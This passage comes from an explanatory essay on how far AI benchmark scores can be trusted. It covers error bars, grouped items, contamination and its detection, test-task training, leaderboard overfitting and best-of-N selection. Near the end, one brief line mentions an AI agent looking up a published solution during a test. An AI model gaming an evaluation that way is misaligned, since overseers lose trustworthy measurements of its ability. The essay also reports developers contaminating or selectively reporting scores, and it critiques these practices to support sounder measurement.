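where p is the score and n is the number of items. A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If researchers drew many samples and worked out an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the pool's true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

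Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges evaluators to report the standard error next to every score, which they seldom did for question-and-answer tests. He treats a test's questions as a sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, and splits the error into two parts. One comes from which questions were sampled, and the other from randomness in the model's answers.

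Evaluators can reduce the second part by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones the model always fails to ones it always passes. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator who ran 500 questions ten times and treated the results as 5,000 separate questions would report a margin of 1.1 points instead of 3.5, even though the repeats added no new questions.

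Another way to remove the randomness is to make the model always give its most likely answer. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time would then get it right every time, and one that gets it right 40% of the time would always get it wrong. The score would be steadier, but the model being tested would behave differently from the one people use.

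### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as five questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may miss all five, so those five provide less information than five unrelated questions. If every group has m items and results within a group have correlation r, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent items. For 100 groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3. The 500 items then give about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score of 80% widens from ±3.5 points to about ±6.1.

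Miller measured the effect on real tests using Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

Grouping could matter a lot for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from just 12 projects. If each project supplied about 42 tasks, a correlation of only 0.05 within projects would triple the variance and widen the margin to ±6.1 points. Unequal shares would widen it further. The correction is unnecessary for predicting how a model will do on new bugs from the same 12 projects, because the projects stay the same. It is needed for a claim about Python projects in general, because the benchmark is then closer to a sample of 12 than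 a sample of 500.

### Comparing two models

Readers often care more about whether one model beats another than about either model's exact score. Suppose model A passes 400 of 500 items (80%) and model B passes 385 (77%). If the two had taken separate tests, the margin of error on the three-point difference would be about ±5.1 points, and the lead could easily be luck.

But they took the same test, so an evaluator can compare them item by item. Suppose both passed 375 items and both failed 90. Those 465 items don't help separate the models. Of the other 35, A alone passed 25 and B alone passed 10. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The margin on the three-point difference is now about ±2.3 points, so the interval excludes zero. This paired comparison narrows the margin because models tend to fail the same questions. If A's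 and B's results had differed on 105 items, split 60 to 45, the lead would still be three points but the margin would be about ±4.

Miller gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and by 2.7 points on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead, the smallest of the three, would be hard to attribute to chance. MATH has 5,000 questions, and the confidence interval around Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. HumanEval has only 164 questions and MGSM only 250 distinct problems, so the intervals around both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

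These calculations also assume that nobody picked the highest score out of many attempts. Developers violate this assumption when they submit several versions of a model and publish the best.

Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, and recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. The maintainers who wrote tasks for FrontierCode spent over 40 hours on each, so writing 1,000 would take them more than 40,000 hours. Having models answer each question several times helps somewhat. In another of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each model answers every question ten times instead of once.

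### Small tests

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many tests of language models are too small to rely on it. One set from a mathematics competition has 15 problems, and some categories of FrontierMath had fewer than three. Tests are small partly because they are expensive to make. CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts, required the work of law students and experienced attorneys, at an estimated cost of $2 million.

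Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests for which they knew the model's true accuracy, then counted how often each type of confidence interval contained it. With 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. On smaller tests, the standard interval can include impossible values. For a model that gets 19 of 20 questions right, it runs from about 85% to 105%. For a model that gets all 20 right, the interval contains only 100%, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain.

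Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of possible accuracies and updates it with the results. Both are easy to compute. The Wilson interval for 19 out of 20 runs from about 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20 from about 84% to 100%. Grouped items remain a problem on small tests, because Miller's correction also gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data. This is a reason for caution about a benchmark drawn from 12 projects, even if it contains many tasks.

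### Rare failures and repeated success

A larger test with no failures can mislead too. Suppose a model completes 500 independent trials without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, here 0.6%. A model that failed 0.6% of the time would still pass all 500 trials about one time in twenty. At that rate, a service would fail 6,000 of every million requests. An evaluator would need about 30,000 trials with no failures to support a claim that the model fails less than once in 10,000 requests.

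Users may also need a model to succeed every time, and an average score can be a poor guide to that. A model that is right 90% of the time on independent tries has a 43% chance of being right eight times in a row (0.9^8), though it is almost certain to be right at least once. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k tries as pass@k, and the chance of success on all k as pass^k. Pass@k is useful to a mathematician who can check each proposed proof and discard the bad ones, while someone who lets the model send payments needs pass^k.

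The average alone does not determine either figure. One model might have a 90% chance of passing each item, while another always passes 90% of the items and always fails the rest. Both score 90% on a single run. Over eight runs, the first passes every time on about 43% of the items and the second on 90% of them. The second model's failures are also easier to plan for, if its users know which items it fails. Evaluators can tell the two models apart only by running the same items repeatedly.

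### Where the items come from

All of this arithmetic depends on the questions being a random sample, and in most benchmarks they aren't. To draw one, makers would need a list of every question that could have gone into the test, or a procedure that gave each question a known chance of selection. Nobody has a list of all school science questions or all software bugs, so makers use whatever items they can find or write. Bean and colleagues documented such convenience samples in their survey. Miller acknowledges that his super-population is hypothetical.

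An error bar therefore covers chance variation in which items were sampled, but not bias in how the makers chose them. It is still useful as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. If two models differ by less than the margin of error for a perfect random sample, the benchmark gives no reason to prefer either.

Researchers can also test the premise directly by altering the items and checking whether the score changes. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned word problems from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers. A problem about Tom's four boxes of six eggs might become one about Maria's seven boxes of eight pens. Models of the time scored differently on different versions of the same problems, and tended to do worse when the numbers changed. Current models also have trouble with small variations, even on questions that most people find easy.

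### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 simple questions, some with images. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on repeated tries.

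The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the lenient measure, which gives credit for at least one success in four tries, all five reached 100%. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ran from 7.6 to 80.1 points. So the models could mostly answer these questions, but many of them could not do so reliably. The strict measure also separated the top five by about 12 points, compared with two on a single try.

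If the strict measure requires sixteen correct answers, from four tries at each of four variants, a model with an independent 97% chance on every answer would pass about 61% of the families. The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain families. This helps anyone who can identify the troublesome kinds of question, and it shows that multiplying an average accuracy by itself can exaggerate the risk. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates can compound until a model fails most tasks with many steps. With independent errors and 97% accuracy at each step, a model would fail more than half of its tasks once they reached 23 steps. In practice, the number of steps depends on whether the errors are concentrated in certain steps and whether the model notices and corrects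 them.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions limits what the results show. They drew up a list of basic skills from social media posts about new models' elementary mistakes. They wrote new "seed" questions for each skill and tried each question four times on each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. It also had to be simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. They call these the "virality criteria".

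This is far from a random sample. A model that fails 20 of 2,000 everyday questions has a failure rate of 1%. If the makers keep only 100 questions that some model failed, and those 20 are among them, the same model fails 20% of the benchmark. The filter also favoured questions that models answer inconsistently, because one wrong answer in twenty was enough to keep a question. The gap between the lenient and strict measures is therefore probably wider than it would be on everyday questions. A model used in the filtering may also be at a disadvantage, because the makers kept questions it had failed, perhaps sometimes through bad luck.

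Kelly and colleagues had a sensible reason for the filter. Questions that every model always answers correctly would cost money and reveal nothing about where models fail. Their results show that on some easy questions an excellent single-try score hides unreliable performance, but not how often an ordinary user will meet such questions.

Scores also depend on the mix of questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%. If all the perception errors came from those questions, the models went wrong at least 1.9 times as often on questions with images as on questions without. The same models would therefore have scored higher on a version with fewer images. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with perception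 than with text and symbols, so someone who only works with text might see both fewer errors and more benefit from extra reasoning.

The benchmark's makers accounted for its grouped structure by redrawing whole families at random 10,000 times to calculate their intervals, which avoids treating four variants as four independent questions. They also kept 432 of the questions private. But the intervals still apply only to questions that passed this filter.

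### When rankings survive

The order of the models may hold even when their scores don't, which is a good answer to much of this criticism. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image-recognition programs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, trying to follow the original procedure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* reports that the programs' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their order stayed almost the same.

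The fall is far too large to be sampling error of the kind a standard error measures, because a score of 75% on 10,000 images has a margin of error of less than one point. Even a careful attempt to collect more items "of the same kind" produced a harder test. Yet anyone who had used the old scores only to choose the better of two programs would usually have chosen correctly.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained each of the main model designs from the ImageNet years from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

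Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, makes the wider argument in an essay with the same title as the book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). He argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase also used in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Researchers put their test sets online and competed over them for years when, under statistical theory, they should have kept them locked away, and the field still made real progress.

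This is a strong argument about how a research field can advance with flawed tests, but as Hardt himself explains, it applies less well to today's language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every design had the same training data, whereas developers train language models on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text. A worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving all the models the same extra training on the task before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the models tested are then no longer the ones a buyer would use.

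Language model benchmarks also tend to combine many tasks into one ranking, which Hardt compares to an election in which each task is a voter. Results from voting theory imply that a more varied set of tasks makes the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first task and loses to it on the other two, so A's total is 5 and B wins with 4. Then two weaker models join, both scoring between A and B on the first task and below A and B on the others. B's rank on the first task drops from second to fourth, its total rises to 6, and A takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, but then the order depends on how much weight each task gets.

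The image results also cover years in which the programs became much more accurate. A ranking can hold well across such a wide range of accuracy and still be unreliable for two models that are a point apart, and buyers often need help choosing between models that close.

A model's ranking doesn't show how good the model is, even if the ranking stays the same on new items. Suppose models A and B score 90% and 80% on the old items, then 60% and 50% on new ones. A company that has to pick one should still pick A. But if the company needs a model that gets at least 75% of its cases right, it would have accepted both based on the old scores, and neither is good enough on the new items. The ranking would also have been the same if the scores had fallen to 20% and 10%, or if both models had a rare failure that none of the items triggered.

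## Prior exposure: whether the test had been seen

A model may also do worse on new items because it had already seen the old ones. The third premise in the argument from score to claim is that the model had not seen the test items before. A fixed test can influence a score in four ways, only some of which are cheating.

The best-known form of prior exposure is contamination, when test items or their answers get into the training data. Adding them on purpose is cheating. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes a form of this cheating that is harder to catch, in which a developer rewords the items so that filters miss them. But reworded items can also get in by accident, through web pages that discuss a benchmark or through training on another model's output. Careful developers search their training data for overlaps with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*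 (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

Developers also commonly train models on tasks that resemble a test but don't include its items, and some do so openly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, describes a method that selects roughly the 10% of a text collection most similar to benchmark examples and trains a model on it.

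Developers also commonly tune models against a test. A developer makes a change, runs the benchmark, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. The test items never enter the training data, but they influence which changes the developer keeps. A developer with many versions of a model can also report just the best score. Choosing a version is a necessary part of releasing a model, not cheating, but the score misleads readers who don't know how many versions there were.

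### What memory adds to a score

Suppose a model remembers 20% of a benchmark's items and always passes those, and it passes 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. If the remembered items are no harder or easier than the others, the model would have passed 60% of them anyway, so memory has added eight points rather than twenty.

Contamination raises a model's score by the share of items it has memorized times its failure rate on unseen items. A model that passes 95% of unseen items would gain only one point from memorizing 20% of the test, so contamination tends to raise weak models' scores more and narrow the gaps between models.

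Strong models can still gain a lot from prior exposure if the items they would otherwise fail require inside knowledge. SWE-bench Verified has such items, because some of its hidden tests require details that the task never mentions. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the task doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1, and the model then wrote the code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so those 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points.

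### Asking models what they remember

To see how much prior exposure models had to SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each of its tasks. GPT-5 had the task's ID, its description, the original human fix and the tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks, but OpenAI published only examples and didn't say how many tasks were affected.

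The examples differ in strength. Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than a task's ID and produced the issue and the fix, including the line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. Those lines were in Astropy's public code until the human fix deleted them, and the harness shows that code to every model that takes the test. The quotation is therefore good evidence that the model had read Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

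GPT-5.2 reproduced from memory the condition that a fix had added to Django's login code, but put it a few lines too early, before the step that looks for the login name under another label. In that position, the condition would reject some valid logins. So a model can have memorized a fix, but not accurately enough to pass the test.

Recall doesn't prove that a model couldn't have worked out the answer. The Django fix adds one short check, which GPT-5.2 could very likely have written without having seen it. A model that recites nothing in 15 turns may still have learned something useful from seeing the task in training, so that result is inconclusive too.

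Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, provide the missing counts, though for four other models. They showed each model a task's ID and small pieces of the issue, one at a time and without the code, and human experts judged whether the replies contained details that were not in the prompt. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but this figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project might guess. Each model recalled part of the actual fix or tests on more than 18% of tasks.

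Another approach is to check submitted solutions for signs of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer set of coding tasks, measured how similar agents' solutions were to the human ones. A model that was reciting would produce a cluster of near-identical copies, and the paper found none. It acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination, since a model could remember the idea of a fix and write it in its own way. *SWE Atlas* also reports that Anthropic screened several versions of SWE-bench for memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

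### Changing the questions

If a model depends on memory, it should do worse on new questions of equal difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write GSM1k, 1,205 problems that match GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about the same number of problems from each set in 15 minutes.

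Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text word for word tended to drop more, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

The best models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough not to need it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model from its company with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. On any twin test, a strong model can show no gap even if it has seen every old item, so these tests measure how much a score is inflated but can't show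 whether exposure occurred. The results are also dated, because GSM8K is now far too easy to separate current models.

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six older models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. When they replaced names with indirect descriptions, average accuracy fell by 7 points, but the new questions may simply have been harder because the models had to work out who or what each description referred to. When they only paraphrased the questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by almost 9 points. DeepSeek-R1 got just 29% of the original questions right, which is so close to guessing that the test harness was probably at fault.

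Reddy and Karmakar also hid either a wrong option or a word in the question and asked the models to fill it in. They flagged an average of 72.5% of questions as memorised and called this far above chance. But their baseline for the hidden word was a random draw from the whole vocabulary. Language models learn by predicting words from context, so a model could often fill in the word without having seen the question.

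Chen and colleagues ran a better-controlled version on code. Their software disguises a project without changing its behaviour. It rewords the issue, renames files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reorders the code and rewrites the part near the bug. They ran tests to confirm that the bug was still there after the code changes and everything else still worked. The four models scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised version of SWE-bench Verified, and renaming lowered scores the most.

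To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to bugs reported after the models' release. The models took more steps on these disguised tasks but passed as many as before, so familiarity is the most likely cause of the drop on the older tasks. It need not be familiarity with the answers, because familiarity with Django's file names also helps a model navigate the code faster. That would be useful to someone who works on Django, but the disguised score is probably the better guide for someone with a private codebase.

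Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose attaching to each benchmark score a degree of confidence, which falls as the gap widens between that score and what the model would score without contamination. Nobody can observe the uncontaminated score, so they look for indirect signs of contamination. One copy of a model passes a question to another, either in full or after several copies have each deleted parts, reworded it and added noise. They argue that if the model has never seen the question, the damaged versions shouldn't lead to better answers than the full one. Several models did better with the damaged versions, which Song and colleagues attribute to scattered cues that revive a memory.

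A more ordinary explanation may be that several rewordings make a question clearer, or that the copies add useful reasoning as they rewrite it. The test also used only 100 questions. Song and colleagues are right that two equal scores can deserve different amounts of trust, but their method doesn't yet measure how much that trust should differ.

Other detectors look for statistical traces, such as a model giving nearly the same answer every time. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, deliberately contaminated small models and found that one such detector did no better than chance in most conditions. It worked only when a model had memorized the text. *DVD* (2026) reports that common detectors also fail when the training data contains only reworded items, although training on these still raises scores. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the problem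 that a correct completion becomes weaker evidence of memorization as models get better at reasoning. Detectors can also find only past contamination, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, and a benchmark that is clean today may be in the next model's training data.

### Near-copies in the training data

With an open model, researchers can search the training data directly. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its earlier data. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since fixed the error.

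Spiesberger and colleagues mainly looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. They then tried some standard filters and the ones developers had described in recent model releases. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

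Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The duplicates were rewritten versions of the items. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model hadn't seen. When they mixed in the duplicates at 4 per 10,000 examples, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly didn't improve. So the model had learned something that helped with new MuSR items but didn't improve its reasoning elsewhere. The evidence for that last point is limited, because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the test related to MuSR even before this training. The researchers also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment shows that duplicates could raise a MuSR score, but not that they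 had raised Olmo's actual score.

Whether all of this should count as contamination is debatable. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a stock exercise that any programming student will have met. A model that learned it from a textbook has learned to program in the usual way. The score is still good evidence of how well the model does routine exercises, but poor evidence that it can solve problems unlike any it has seen.

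### Training for the kind of test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that preparing a model for a type of test is "not a malpractice" but makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more preparation than others. In their study of 56 models without chat training, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models trained with the same amount of computation.

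They then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for mathematics. The differences between older and newer models shrank to about half a point. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

A further experiment suggests that the newer models' lead on MMLU didn't come from memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the models normally don't see a list of options. The harness scores each possible answer by the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the question. In this format the newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. The newer models had become better at answering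 multiple-choice questions, which a reader of their MMLU scores could easily have mistaken for greater knowledge.

As a correction, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving all models the same practice before testing them. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The proposal's great advantage is that evaluators don't need to find out what was in the training data. But they do need suitable practice material, and they must be able to train every model they compare, which is often impossible with commercial ones.

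In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative method needs only one example with a known answer. The model practises on that example, then answers the benchmark's questions many times and learns from its most frequent answer to each. To check that the model wasn't just adapting to particular questions, they had models practise on half of a test and scored them on the other half, and the results were almost the same.

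Wang and Heckel used this method to compare small mathematics models with versions that other teams had trained further to reason. The further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points before practice, but most of that lead disappeared afterward. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead. So practice doesn't erase all differences between models, which is a good reason to take the correction seriously.

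### How repeated feedback uses up a test

Even a secret test loses value if people keep asking for their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains why with an attack on a leaderboard. Suppose a competition has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and a contestant submits 400 sets of random guesses. Each set scores about 50%, with small differences due to luck. The contestant keeps the sets that scored above 50% and combines them by majority vote on each question, which adds up their small advantages over chance. The combined entry would score about 57% on this test but 50% on new questions, because the contestant knows nothing about the subject.

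When developers try hundreds of small changes and keep those that raise the score, the process is similar to submitting random guesses, except that some of the changes really help. Others just happen to suit those particular test items. This is called adaptive overfitting because each new attempt depends on earlier scores. The error formula for random samples doesn't allow for it.

Blum and Hardt limit the damage by giving out less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

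1. It scores each submission privately and compares the result with the contestant's best published score.
2. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

With a margin of one percentage point, a contestant can see at most about a hundred improvements, however many entries they submit. They learn nothing from the small differences that the attack depends on. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions makes it ten times larger. Blum and Hardt's bound on the Ladder's error grows by only about a quarter over the same range.

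The attack shows that overfitting can happen, not that it usually does. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition to predict photo quality. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the originals. They suggest that people who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their best are already doing what the Ladder would make them do.

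The protection weakens if one contestant uses many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also requires an organiser who controls the answers. Developers can download a public language model benchmark and run it privately as often as they like, so nobody can withhold the score.

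### The best of 27

Choosing the best of many versions raises a score even if nobody learns anything from earlier attempts. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. An 80% score on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the highest score would be about 3.6 points too high. The gain is usually smaller when all the versions take the same test, because a lucky choice of items raises all their scores.

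On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Companies could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 in the same period, and Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs. They disclose that many of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

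Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to measure the effect of luck, got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would then score about 22 points too high.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the difference is just noise. That is true, but a company benefits from noise when it can publish the luckier result. LMArena's criticism of a simulation in the paper is stronger. Singh and colleagues report the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena says the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the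 researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

New votes do reduce the error, by about half if a model keeps its 3,000 early votes and gets 3,000 more after release. A fixed benchmark's items stay the same, so its error isn't corrected this way. LMArena also argues that any large gain must come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best version. This is partly right when the versions really differ, but the winner is only the version that Arena's voters like best.

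The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, under a policy it published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues want a public limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. LMArena didn't accept the ban, but it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. That seems a reasonable response to lucky scores, but readers still can't see how the other versions did.

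Private testing also benefits developers by letting them collect users' prompts. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a model as judge and isn't the leaderboard itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much such training would raise a model's ranking on Chatbot Arena, but it fits the other evidence that practice on similar tasks raises scores.

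### Private, dated and replaceable items

The obvious remedy is to keep the items secret. OpenAI recommends having experts write benchmarks privately, and protecting anything public with passwords or canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files. It works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions also copy the string.

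Keeping a test secret makes its errors harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks only because it could read them. Secrecy is also incomplete, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues held back some extra problems in case GSM1k leaked that way. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently trained open models reached 95%. Other test makers could do the same so that outsiders can eventually check the questions, though only after people have relied on the scores.

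Benchmark makers can also use dated items and test each model only on those newer than its training data. This is the best protection against memorised answers, and outsiders can read the items. But it doesn't address practice on similar tasks or stop an agent from looking up a published solution during the test. *SWE Atlas* recommends switching off internet access to prevent such lookups. There may also be too few new items. Chen and colleagues point out that rolling collections of recent software bugs are small and cover few types of problem.

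Regularly replacing test items makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 70% on January's items and its successor scores 75% on June's, the successor may be better or June's items may be easier. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) contrasts scores of about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. It argues that contamination had inflated the older scores, but concedes that the newer tasks were also longer and harder. The two scores alone can't show how much of the gap came from contamination and how much from the harder tasks.

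Makers can deal with this by also running the older model on June's items, but they have to pay for those runs, and the company may have withdrawn the model by then. The comparison is clean only if the older model predates the new items, which it normally does. The newer model may have trained on text from as late as May, so the makers need to know when its training data ends, and they usually have to rely on its developer for that date.

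## Construct validity: whether the questions measure the ability named

Even if a benchmark's questions are new to a model, well sampled and correctly graded, the score measures only how well the model answers questions of that kind. The fourth premise is that such questions measure the ability named in the claim.

A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which Messick called construct under-representation. Its scores can also depend on something other than that ability, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. Most tests have both faults to some degree.

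### A reasoning test made of word problems

Suppose a benchmark presented as a test of reasoning consists of school word problems. In one, a shop sells pens in boxes of eight, Maria buys three boxes and gives away five pens, and the model has to work out how many she has left.

Every problem in such a test has one numerical answer and supplies all the facts needed to reach it. The test therefore leaves out a lot of reasoning, such as identifying missing facts, weighing conflicting evidence and finding the flaw in an argument.

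The scores also depend on reading and arithmetic. Suppose model A reasons correctly on 90% of the problems but makes an arithmetic mistake on one in six of those, while model B reasons correctly on 80% and makes no arithmetic mistakes. B scores 80% and A scores 75%, although A is better at reasoning, which is what the makers say they are measuring. If both models had a calculator, A would score higher.

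The creators of GSM8K, which consists of problems like this, recognized the issue and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would instead change the benchmark so that a model could answer "3 × 8 − 5" and leave the calculation to the grader. Scores would then not depend on whether testers supply a calculator. They also suggest rating how much reading and how much logic each problem requires, because GSM8K's creators attributed its difficulty to both. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning requires further justification.

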